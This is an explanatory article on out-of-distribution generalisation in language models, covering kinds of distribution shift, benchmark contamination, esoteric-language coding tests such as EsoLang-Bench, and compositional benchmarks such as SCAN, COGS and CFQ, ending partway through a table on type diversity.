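# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

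## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training data?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on inputs drawn from a different probability distribution than its training data. Models need this ability outside the laboratory, where a diagnostic system is used on patients and with scanners unlike those in its training set, and a language model gets questions about events after its training ended. Researchers have studied out-of-distribution generalisation for more than a decade, much of that time with models whose training data they could inspect. Models trained on much of the web complicate this work, because it is often unclear what their training data leaves out.

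A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that can draw on every earlier token in the text when processing each token. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that it predicts the next token better across a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. After training, a model can still adapt to a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (in-context learning).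 It can also write out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer (a chain of thought).

### Random and shifted test sets

For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually tested generalisation with a random split, shuffling a dataset, training a model on most of it and testing on the rest. The test examples are new to the model but in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same sources as the training examples and share their quirks. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports large gains on such tests. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, the standard parsing score rose from above 80% at the end of the 1990s to as high as 96%. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later.

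Models with scores like these then failed on shifted splits, in which researchers deliberately make the test data differ from the training data. For example, they might put all the long sentences in the test set, or train on government documents and test on telephone calls. A model can score high on a random split and low on any of these, so it is useful to ask exactly what changed between training and test.

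### Covariate, label and full shift

Let x be an input and y the correct output for it. The probability of meeting the pair factorises as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

where p(x) gives how often each input turns up, and p(y | x) gives which output is right for that input and so describes the task. A distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between training and test. Either factor can change alone, or both can change together.

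A shop might train a classifier to label its software reviews as positive or negative, then start selling games and attract younger reviewers who write in slang. The new reviews differ from those in training, but a complaint should still be labelled negative. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same.

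Now suppose the shop wants to detect toxic language in the same reviews instead. A polite but damning review that was labelled "negative" is now labelled "harmless". p(x) stays the same, but p(y | x) changes. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, while others call it concept shift.

Finally, the shop applies its software classifier to cosmetics. The vocabulary is different, and some familiar sentences have also changed their meaning: "it doesn't run" is a complaint about a program and praise for a mascara. Both factors have moved, which makes this a full shift. (Hupkes and colleagues use the mascara sentence to illustrate label shift, and for that one sentence it is. In a real move from software to cosmetics the rest of the text would change as well.)

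Label shift is awkward to test directly because, if the same input has one correct answer in training and a contradictory one in the test, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the input. "Mascara review: it doesn't run" and "Software review: it doesn't run" are different values of x, so they can have different labels without contradiction. A prompt does the same for tasks. When the instruction "is this comment toxic?" is part of the input, a change of task becomes a change in p(x). Much of the literature assumes covariate shift from the outset. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) extends the idea from inputs to tasks. It studies models that are trained on a sample of tasks and then have to infer, from examples in the prompt, a task outside the region the sample came from.

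### Frequency and support

When p(x) changes, the size of the change matters less than whether some of the new inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs to which that distribution gives non-zero probability.

Suppose 90% of a classifier's training reviews concern software and 10% concern kitchenware, and after training it is right on 95% of software reviews and 70% of kitchenware reviews. On a random held-out test, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. If a test reverses the proportions, it scores 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 70 = 72.5%. Anyone who knew the two separate scores could have computed this twenty-point loss in advance, because the test contains no new kind of input. Mascara reviews, however, had probability zero in training, so no weighting of the two scores predicts the classifier's accuracy on them.

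*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) formally defines two kinds of generalisation and studies both with small arithmetic programs. Density generalisation is performance under a frequency shift, where the training and test distributions have the same support but different probabilities over it. Support generalisation is performance on a test distribution whose support does not overlap with that of the training distribution. Many real tests fall between the two, with some inputs inside the training support and some outside.

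*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a numerical experiment on support shift, in which a transformer was trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between −1 and 0. The model was accurate on the training interval, but its accuracy fell sharply outside it. Unfamiliar magnitudes cannot explain the failure, because the test inputs were no larger in size than the training inputs. In a related test on the function f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5, the inputs moved gradually outside the training range, and the predictions failed abruptly at its edge even though the function is the same straight line throughout.

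A low test loss does not determine how a model behaves on prompts that have zero probability under the training distribution. The position paper *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a toy language made up of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The language has two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a ever follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so its training probability is zero, though a model could still respect the first rule by adding "bb". The test loss, which is the average penalty for poor predictions on held-out strings, excludes such prompts because they never occur. Two models can therefore both reach the lowest possible test loss and complete "abaa" in entirely different ways.

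In the experiment, a transformer trained only on valid strings completed invalid eight-letter prompts in line with the matching rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models received an additional training signal, one for the rule and the other against it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. Since the loss cannot explain the 43.7%, Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

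*Contextures* (2025) argues that for models pretrained on very large datasets, it is enough to study changes in the frequency of inputs that already have nonzero probability under the training distribution. Its reasons are that a test sample that never appeared in pretraining is very unlikely, and that practitioners commonly fine-tune on the new distribution anyway. This is plausible for broad kinds of text but much less so for whole inputs, since most long passages that a user types have never existed before. A tiny probability may also be little better than none. Reizinger and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of pretraining text, that a distribution can match the training distribution to within any chosen tolerance and still give the wrong answer to long in-context learning prompts, because such prompts are so rare that errors on them barely affect the loss.

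### Six types of generalisation

The mathematics does not determine which differences between training and test data are worth studying. Hupkes and colleagues sorted the NLP literature along five axes: the motive for a study, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, the source of the shift and where the shift occurs in the training pipeline. Their project, GenBench, also provides a card for recording these choices for each experiment. The six types of generalisation are the best-known part of the scheme.

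| Type in Hupkes and colleagues | What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Combinations of parts that each occurred in training | Interpreting familiar words in an unfamiliar arrangement |
| Structural | Word forms or sentence forms | Inflecting an invented word |
| Across tasks | The task | Fine-tuning on one set of prompted tasks, testing on another |
| Across languages | The language | Fine-tuning on English labels, testing on Japanese |
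| Across domains | Subject, style, community or date | Judging reviews of a newly launched product |
| Robustness | A pattern from the training data no longer holds | Classifying sentence pairs when "not" has stopped being a clue |

The robustness row concerns shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In popular datasets for this task, negation in the second sentence was so strongly associated with the label "contradiction" that models could often answer from that sentence alone.

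Researchers use "structural" in two senses. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a model's ability to produce or recognise grammatical words and sentences of a kind missing from its training data, regardless of meaning. Researchers studying compositional generalisation use it for a known phrase structure in a new position, where the model must also get the meaning right, and contrast this with a known word in a new position. From here on, "grammatical generalisation" means extending rules of word form and sentence form, "structural novelty" means a known phrase structure in a new position, and "lexical novelty" means a known word in a new position.

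Where the distribution shift occurs in the pipeline determines what a result can show. In the classic setup, the researcher controls a single training set and a single test set. When the shift is between fine-tuning and test data, the researcher still controls both, but the model has already gone through a much larger pretraining stage. When someone prompts a pretrained model directly, the only possible comparison is between the pretraining corpus and the test data, and often only the developer can make it. A study can also examine the shift from pretraining to fine-tuning data, or several shifts at once.

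The same input can be in-distribution for one of these training stages and out-of-distribution for another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be in-distribution for the pretraining corpus but out-of-distribution for the instruction data used in fine-tuning. If the model fails on it, the problem is instruction following rather than missing knowledge, and the remedy is different.

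Hupkes and colleagues used their scheme to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers; the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers over 700 experiments. In the earlier count, domain shifts were the most common subject, at more than 30% of studies, and grammatical and cross-lingual generalisation were the least common. The vast majority of experiments involved covariate shift. Almost half used corpora that differ naturally, while only 11% generated all their data, although that is the usual method for studying compositional generalisation. These counts are a rough description of the field, because the search covered only papers with some form of "generalise" or "generalisation" in the title or abstract, and cross-lingual papers often use the term "transfer" instead.

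In the review, Hupkes and colleagues also found a growing category they call assumed shift, in which a paper claims to test generalisation without establishing how the test data relate to the training data. Most such cases involved pretrained models tested directly. Hupkes and colleagues suspect the main cause is the use of ever larger general-purpose corpora, many of which outsiders cannot access.

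### Why "out-of-distribution" is a contested label

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object that the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is ambiguous. The standard definition requires only that two distributions differ, so it groups together four meaningful kinds of OOD data that they distinguish. They worry that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

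Web-scale pretraining makes it harder to tell whether test data is out-of-distribution. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens and, as *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) notes, are increasingly proprietary. A researcher may fine-tune a model on film reviews, test it on restaurant reviews and call the result out-of-distribution, when the pretraining corpus already contained many restaurant reviews. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that any drop in performance then reflects the distance between the test data and everything the model has trained on, which may be far smaller than the distance between the test data and the fine-tuning data.

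A model can seem to generalise to a new domain when its training data already included that domain. CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs from the web, impressed researchers with its accuracy on sketches and paintings, which earlier models trained on photographs handled badly. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found at least 16 million sketches, paintings or similar renditions in a web dataset of about 200 million images, of the kind used to train CLIP. When they trained CLIP models on 57 million natural images alone, performance on renditions dropped markedly, so much of the apparent generalisation had come from training on renditions. The effect could differ in degree for language models, but anyone who tests them on a genre without knowing how much of it was in the corpus could make the same mistake.

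Even with full access to the corpus, how far a test item is from the training data depends on which features one compares. The programs x + x and 2 × x behave identically but differ in form, so Voigt and colleagues measure distance in two separate spaces. Similarly, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) found training items that share little wording with a test item but are equivalent to it in content. Comparing texts would also not reveal every kind of shift. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

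A purely geometric criterion does not help much either. Under this criterion, a model interpolates when a test point lies within the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region containing them all, and extrapolates otherwise. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. By that standard, virtually every test of a language model is extrapolation, including a random split. Compressing the data first makes the answer depend on the compression. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) found nearly all test points inside the hull in 2, 4 or 8 dimensions and only about half in 16.

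In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) measured the similarity between benchmark tasks and language models' pretraining corpora using word statistics, numerical representations of meaning, and how well a model predicted each text. When a single task was translated out of English, accuracy fell as the text became less similar to the mostly English corpus. Across a varied set of benchmark tasks, however, none of the measures correlated reliably with accuracy or significantly with one another. The models had at most about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and Yauney and colleagues acknowledge that all the benchmarks may have been too similar to the corpora for differences to show. In an example that does not depend on scale, they point out that it is easy to tell whether a post came from a bicycle forum or a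 computer-science forum but nearly impossible to tell whether it was posted before or after noon, even though the text is equally similar to the training data in both cases.

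## How can anyone tell that a test lies outside a model's training data?

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test. Developers routinely do this to check for contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Contamination makes a model look better than it is. The usual search breaks each test item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and looks for the same runs in the training documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports a search of all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. The search found little contamination, affecting at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The paper also notes that this method will not find test items that have been paraphrased or translated.

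### Paraphrased and translated copies

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss, using Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They converted benchmark items and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content. Another language model judged whether the closest training texts were semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve them would be enough to solve the test item. The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

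The MBPP figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a typical exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large body of code will contain several such functions. More seriously, one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error.

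Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning puzzles. They chose MuSR because they had found no duplicates of it in the data they searched. They generated four duplicates of each puzzle in one half of the benchmark and mixed them into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this set, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half of the benchmark than a model fine-tuned without the duplicates. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. Contamination can therefore raise a model's score on a test item even when the training data contain no version of that item.

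The size of the effect in real training is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate the rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples, and MBPP's exercises are much more common on the web than MuSR's puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during fine-tuning.

Translation causes a similar problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus translated across 36 languages, warns that translated test items can escape text-overlap checks and still inflate scores. However, its controlled experiment on decontamination showed no consistent advantage for either of the two settings it compared. A match in the corpus is good evidence that a test item is not new, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the item is new. Outsiders can search only the few corpora that developers publish.

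### New test items

When a model's training data isn't public, researchers can write new problems in the style of an existing benchmark and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a new set modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites accuracy gaps of up to 8% between the two sets for some models. If the two sets are equally hard, a gap like this suggests that a model learned something specific to the old problems.

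Similar scores on the old and new problems would not show that a model generalises out of distribution, because the new problems were designed to be like the old ones and the web contains a lot of school maths. The MuSR result also implies that comparing these scores can miss some contamination, because duplicates of the old problems in the training data could raise scores on the new ones too.

Evaluators can also use problems published after the model's training cutoff. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes one such benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which collects programming contest problems and records their release dates, so evaluators can select those newer than a given model. This works only if developers disclose cutoff dates and someone keeps adding problems. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench ends in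 April 2025, so models released in 2026 may have trained on all of it. A recent problem is also not necessarily new in content, because it may need an algorithm that appears in thousands of older solutions. Voigt and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how far a new problem lies from the training data without access to those data.

### Training data with known gaps

Researchers who control the training data can be certain what it does not contain. Voigt and colleagues built their set of arithmetic programs for this purpose, so they know how far every test program is from the training set. Others remove a grammatical construction from a corpus before training on it, or train a model on invented facts that no earlier text can contain. Training from scratch is expensive, so most of these models are small. Invented facts also work with large pretrained models, but there only the fact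 is new, and the rest of the test may closely resemble the pretraining data.

### Distance measured from internal activations

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few features out of a large set. Their reasoning was that if a text is unlike the training data, the autoencoder should need more features to describe the activations, or should describe them less accurately. Their "energy score" combines the two signs:

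F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector for one token, z contains the strength of each feature, and Dz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's own training set. In the second term, pᵢ is the fraction of that training set on which feature i is active. A feature active half the time adds nothing, because log 1 = 0, while a feature active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 per unit of strength.

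They first tested the idea on a model with a known gap in its training data. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, and then added typing errors to the test stories. As the share of words with an error rose from zero to 100%, the number of active features rose almost linearly, by nearly 30%.

The results are harder to interpret for a model trained on the web. Typing errors also activated extra features in Llama 3.1 8B, but they are common in web text, so these inputs were probably uncommon in Llama's training data rather than absent from it. The autoencoder for Llama was also trained on chatbot conversations, so its baseline for a normal input reflects those conversations and not the pretraining corpus. A high score can show that an input is unusual for the model, but not that it lies outside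 the support of the training distribution. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which Suresh and colleagues did not have for the OpenAI models in their study.

### EsoLang-Bench

Outsiders can't see the training corpus or the activations of most commercial models, but they can choose test material that is scarce on the web. Sharma and Chopra did this with EsoLang-Bench, first released in March 2026. It has 80 programming problems for models to solve in five esoteric languages. People invented these languages as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone uses them for practical work.

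The problems are easy for recent models. They range from adding two integers to textbook algorithms, with 20 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and the best solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, although every prompt included documentation for the language.

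| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands acting on a tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, which the program can cross in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
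| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

These are the best results from five prompting strategies. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The most successful strategy let the model revise its program up to five times in response to the interpreter's output, but no model solved any problem above the easiest level. Examples helped more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 study of four other languages. Sharma and Chopra report that accuracy in one of them, Pyth, rose from 16.7% to 30.8%, and they attribute the gain to Pyth being close enough to Python for a model to apply what it has learned about Python.

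The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded from the first results that code generation by current models relies on memorised training data rather than "genuine programming reasoning". This conclusion assumes that the benchmark's languages are hard for models because they are rare.

The evidence that esoteric languages are rare in training data is rough. Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub repositories whose owners had tagged them with each language's name, and found between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many for Python as for the esoteric languages. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* put the range at 1,000 to 100,000. These ratios also don't measure how much code in an esoteric language a model has seen. In a Brown University assignment, students must find an esoteric language that AI cannot handle by default, and the instructions warn that a fair bit of Brainfuck code already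 exists.

### Rare, or hard by design?

An alternative explanation is that these languages are so awkward that writing correct programs in them would be hard even with plenty of practice. A Brainfuck program that adds two integers has to read each digit as a character, keep track of signs and carries, and convert the result back into characters, all with eight commands.

The scores do not closely track how rare a language is. By Sharma and Chopra's count, Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck, yet models did best in it. Despite these counts, they describe Befunge-98 as one of the better-resourced languages, where programs usually compile but often give wrong answers, and Whitespace as one of the scarcer ones, where most programs fail to compile.

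Sharma and Chopra give both explanations in their main text and call the deliberately exotic syntax the more important one, but in an appendix they argue that rarity is the main cause. They point out that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and produced new mathematical results, so difficulty alone does not push accuracy close to zero. They add that models write good code in Rust and other less common mainstream languages.

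Neither argument separates the two explanations. The Python scores show that models can solve the problems, but the doubt is about how hard the solutions are to express. Rust is far more common than Brainfuck and also far less awkward. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a firm causal claim would need a controlled experiment, such as one using an artificial language with varying amounts of training exposure. They also report no human baseline, though one of them solved most of the problems using the same documentation and an interpreter. This shows that the tasks are feasible but not how hard they are.

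Rare languages with an ordinary design are a better test. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, used Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages that had no stable release until 2024. They translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave them to GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models without documentation. Accuracy was 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in five less common languages such as Lua and Racket, and at most about 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Most failures in the two new languages were syntax errors.

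Giagnorio and colleagues then increased the models' exposure to the same languages. Further pretraining on the little Gleam and MoonBit code available raised accuracy on the hard problems to nearly 15%, and combining this with the instruction-following ability of an existing model raised it above 25%. So rarity can cause near-total failure even when a language's design is not unusual, at least in these older models and without documentation.

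Newer models have similar trouble with FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), none of the models tried on the Instruct-100 or Tutorial-44 test sets wrote a valid program without documentation. On Open-32, which has more self-contained problems, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks without documentation. How well a model knows FORM can thus depend on which parts of the language a task requires.

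### The same languages with tools

In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with coding agents, which can edit files and run programs any number of times. The agents had three attempts at each of the 80 problems in four of the languages, excluding Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% on average, including every problem in Whitespace, where no model had solved any before. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

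The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. To add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

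Weaker agents needed more than written advice to use generators. With that advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, but a library of helper code raised its score to 64.

These results count against the conclusion on the project page. GPT-5.4 could work out correct solutions in languages where it had scored close to zero, once it could run code and use a program to do the bookkeeping. The results also suggest that much of the original difficulty came from the design of the languages, since writing 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck by hand would be tedious for people too. Familiarity still mattered, because the agents succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar task into a Python task.

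Sharma and colleagues now claim only that the programming languages in their test are rare. A public code corpus contains roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. The researchers no longer claim that the languages are out-of-distribution in a formal sense, because they cannot inspect the training data of the strongest models. They propose constructing a new programming language to avoid this uncertainty.

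## Can models interpret new combinations of known words and rules?

Researchers often test compositional generalisation with small artificial languages, whose designers choose which combinations of words and rules to leave out of the training data.

These tests are based on the principle of compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes as the view that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts determine what it means. Anyone who knows the words and grammar of "the dog chased the cat" can therefore work out "the cat chased the dog". Supporters point out that people understand a vast number of expressions the first time they meet them (productivity), and that people who understand one expression can usually understand others that recombine its parts (systematicity). Opponents reply that both abilities have limits, and that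 meaning can also depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting. Artificial languages avoid this dispute because their designers make them compositional.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks do not explain why human thought is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas restate the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Any mind that can understand this sentence can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and vice versa.

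A system that works with symbols has this property by default. It represents the sentence as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing and a, b and c are the three people. It needs a separate symbol for each part of that formula, and it can use the same symbols to build I(b, c, a). A neural network might instead represent the first sentence as a pattern of activity with no separate parts for Ann, Bill and Claire, and then nothing ensures that it can represent the second.

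Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a repair that gives the network features such as "John-agent", "loves" and "Mary-patient". This fails when the network has to represent two facts at once, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A separate feature for every combination, such as "agent of loving Mary", would distinguish them, but the network would then need roughly as many features as the language has sentences.

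They granted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, but argued that the symbolic system would then explain the behaviour and the network would only be the hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes this as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic language of thought is not an alternative to that language.

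To meet the challenge, a network must therefore be guaranteed to be systematic, not just succeed occasionally. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could memorise all four and perform perfectly, but memorisation would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and never just three. A high test score alone is therefore not enough to meet the challenge, but failures on combinations of familiar parts do show that a network lacks the guarantee.

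### What SCAN, COGS and CFQ test

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released SCAN, a dataset for translating commands into sequences of actions. Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. Both datasets leave specific combinations out of training.

| | SCAN | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | look opposite left twice | A hedgehog ate the cake. |
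| Correct output | TURN LEFT, TURN LEFT, LOOK, TURN LEFT, TURN LEFT, LOOK | \*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄) |
| Held out of training | "jump" in any longer command (it appears only alone) | "hedgehog" as an object (it appears only as a subject) |
| Test input | jump opposite left twice | The baby liked the hedgehog. |

In the COGS formula, each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ is the act of eating and x₄ is the cake. The asterisk stands for "the", and the theme is what the agent eats.

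COGS contains 21 kinds of test, and 18 involve lexical novelty, as in the hedgehog example. The other three involve structural novelty. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest phrases or clauses more deeply than any training sentence, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS by Li and colleagues, concentrates on structural novelty and adds constructions such as questions and relative clauses.

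In CFQ, a dataset that Keysers and colleagues released in 2020, models translate questions into database queries. The dataset defines new combinations statistically. Atoms are the basic units, and compounds are combinations of them. Atom divergence measures how much the frequencies of atoms differ between the training and test sets, and compound divergence does the same for compounds. Both run from 0 to 1. If the training set consists of "walk left" and "jump right", and the test set of "walk right" and "jump left", atom divergence is 0 because each word is equally common in both sets, and compound divergence is 1 because the sets share no pair of words.

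CFQ's hardest splits maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence low, as *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) explains. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses splits of SCAN built on the same principle. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as compound divergence rose, and concluded that this measure captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. Kim and Linzen object that such a split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. In COGS, they kept the tested combinations of words and grammatical roles out of the training data.

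### From early failures to pretrained models

Kim and Linzen trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) on COGS, with no pretraining. The models were 96–99% accurate on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the held-out combinations, transformers averaged 35% and the two kinds of LSTM 16% and 32%. Nearly all the successes involved lexical novelty, and accuracy on the three structural cases was at or near zero. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Showing each held-out word in 100 training examples instead of one helped, but only with lexical novelty.

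Models could fail just as badly on lexical novelty. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, report that an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong. A similar model got only 6.08% of the lexical cases in COGS wrong, so the difficulty depended heavily on the dataset. Other researchers later reached near-perfect scores on benchmarks such as SCAN and COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of these methods either added training data or changed the architecture drastically, and that nobody had shown the new architectures to work at scale beyond the benchmarks.

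Pretrained language models have no trouble with COGS sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned", according to a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues. But English text is full of subjects like "the pizza in the oven", so pretrained models already know this structure, unlike models trained only on COGS. Researchers still use these benchmarks to compare training methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, uses SCAN, COGS, CFQ and a set of geography questions to compare fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning.

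### Why were new structures harder than new words?

Kim and Linzen suggested that higher accuracy on COGS would require an architecture with a stronger built-in bias towards sentence structure than transformers or LSTMs have. Later studies reached the same conclusion, but most tested COGS or variants of it, so researchers could have mistaken a peculiarity of one dataset for a limit of the architecture.

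Another explanation is that the test is unfair. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that some tests require generalisations the training data cannot support. They define fairness using an imaginary learner that memorises, in a lookup table, every argument it sees each function take. One such function might be the rule that joins a subject to the rest of the sentence. A training set is fair if it includes every kind of argument that each function will take in the test. By this standard, it is fair to test "the hedgehog" as an object, because its formula has the same form as those of other simple nouns that appear as objects in training, but unfair to test "the cake on the table" as a subject, because no subject in training has a formula of that form.

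Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, find this standard too strict because it would rule out structural novelty altogether, which people handle easily. Their example is a sentence whose subject is a 32-word phrase about a hedgehog that ate cake and went to sleep in a burrow. Few readers will have seen a subject with exactly that structure, but most can understand it. People have some advantage in this comparison, because they have heard years of varied language, while a COGS model has seen about 24,000 examples from a small grammar.

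Moisio and colleagues base their own explanation on that difference in variety. They define type diversity as the number of ways a phrase of a given type is built in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" are built the same way and count once, while "a cat on a mat" is built a second way. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, counting proper names. A model therefore gets plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that different kinds of noun phrase are.

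To test this, they added other kinds of noun phrase to COGS and measured accuracy on subjects such as "the cake on the table", which never appeared in training. Each row below also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except more sentences of the original kinds | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7% |
| Phrases with "-ing" verbs in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat on a mat. | 6.2% |
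| The same phrases in objects | … saw a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | A big dog … a small mouse. | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | … a small mouse that walked. | 55.4% |
| Plurals | Big dogs … saw cats … | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | Big dogs … see cats … | 73.3% |
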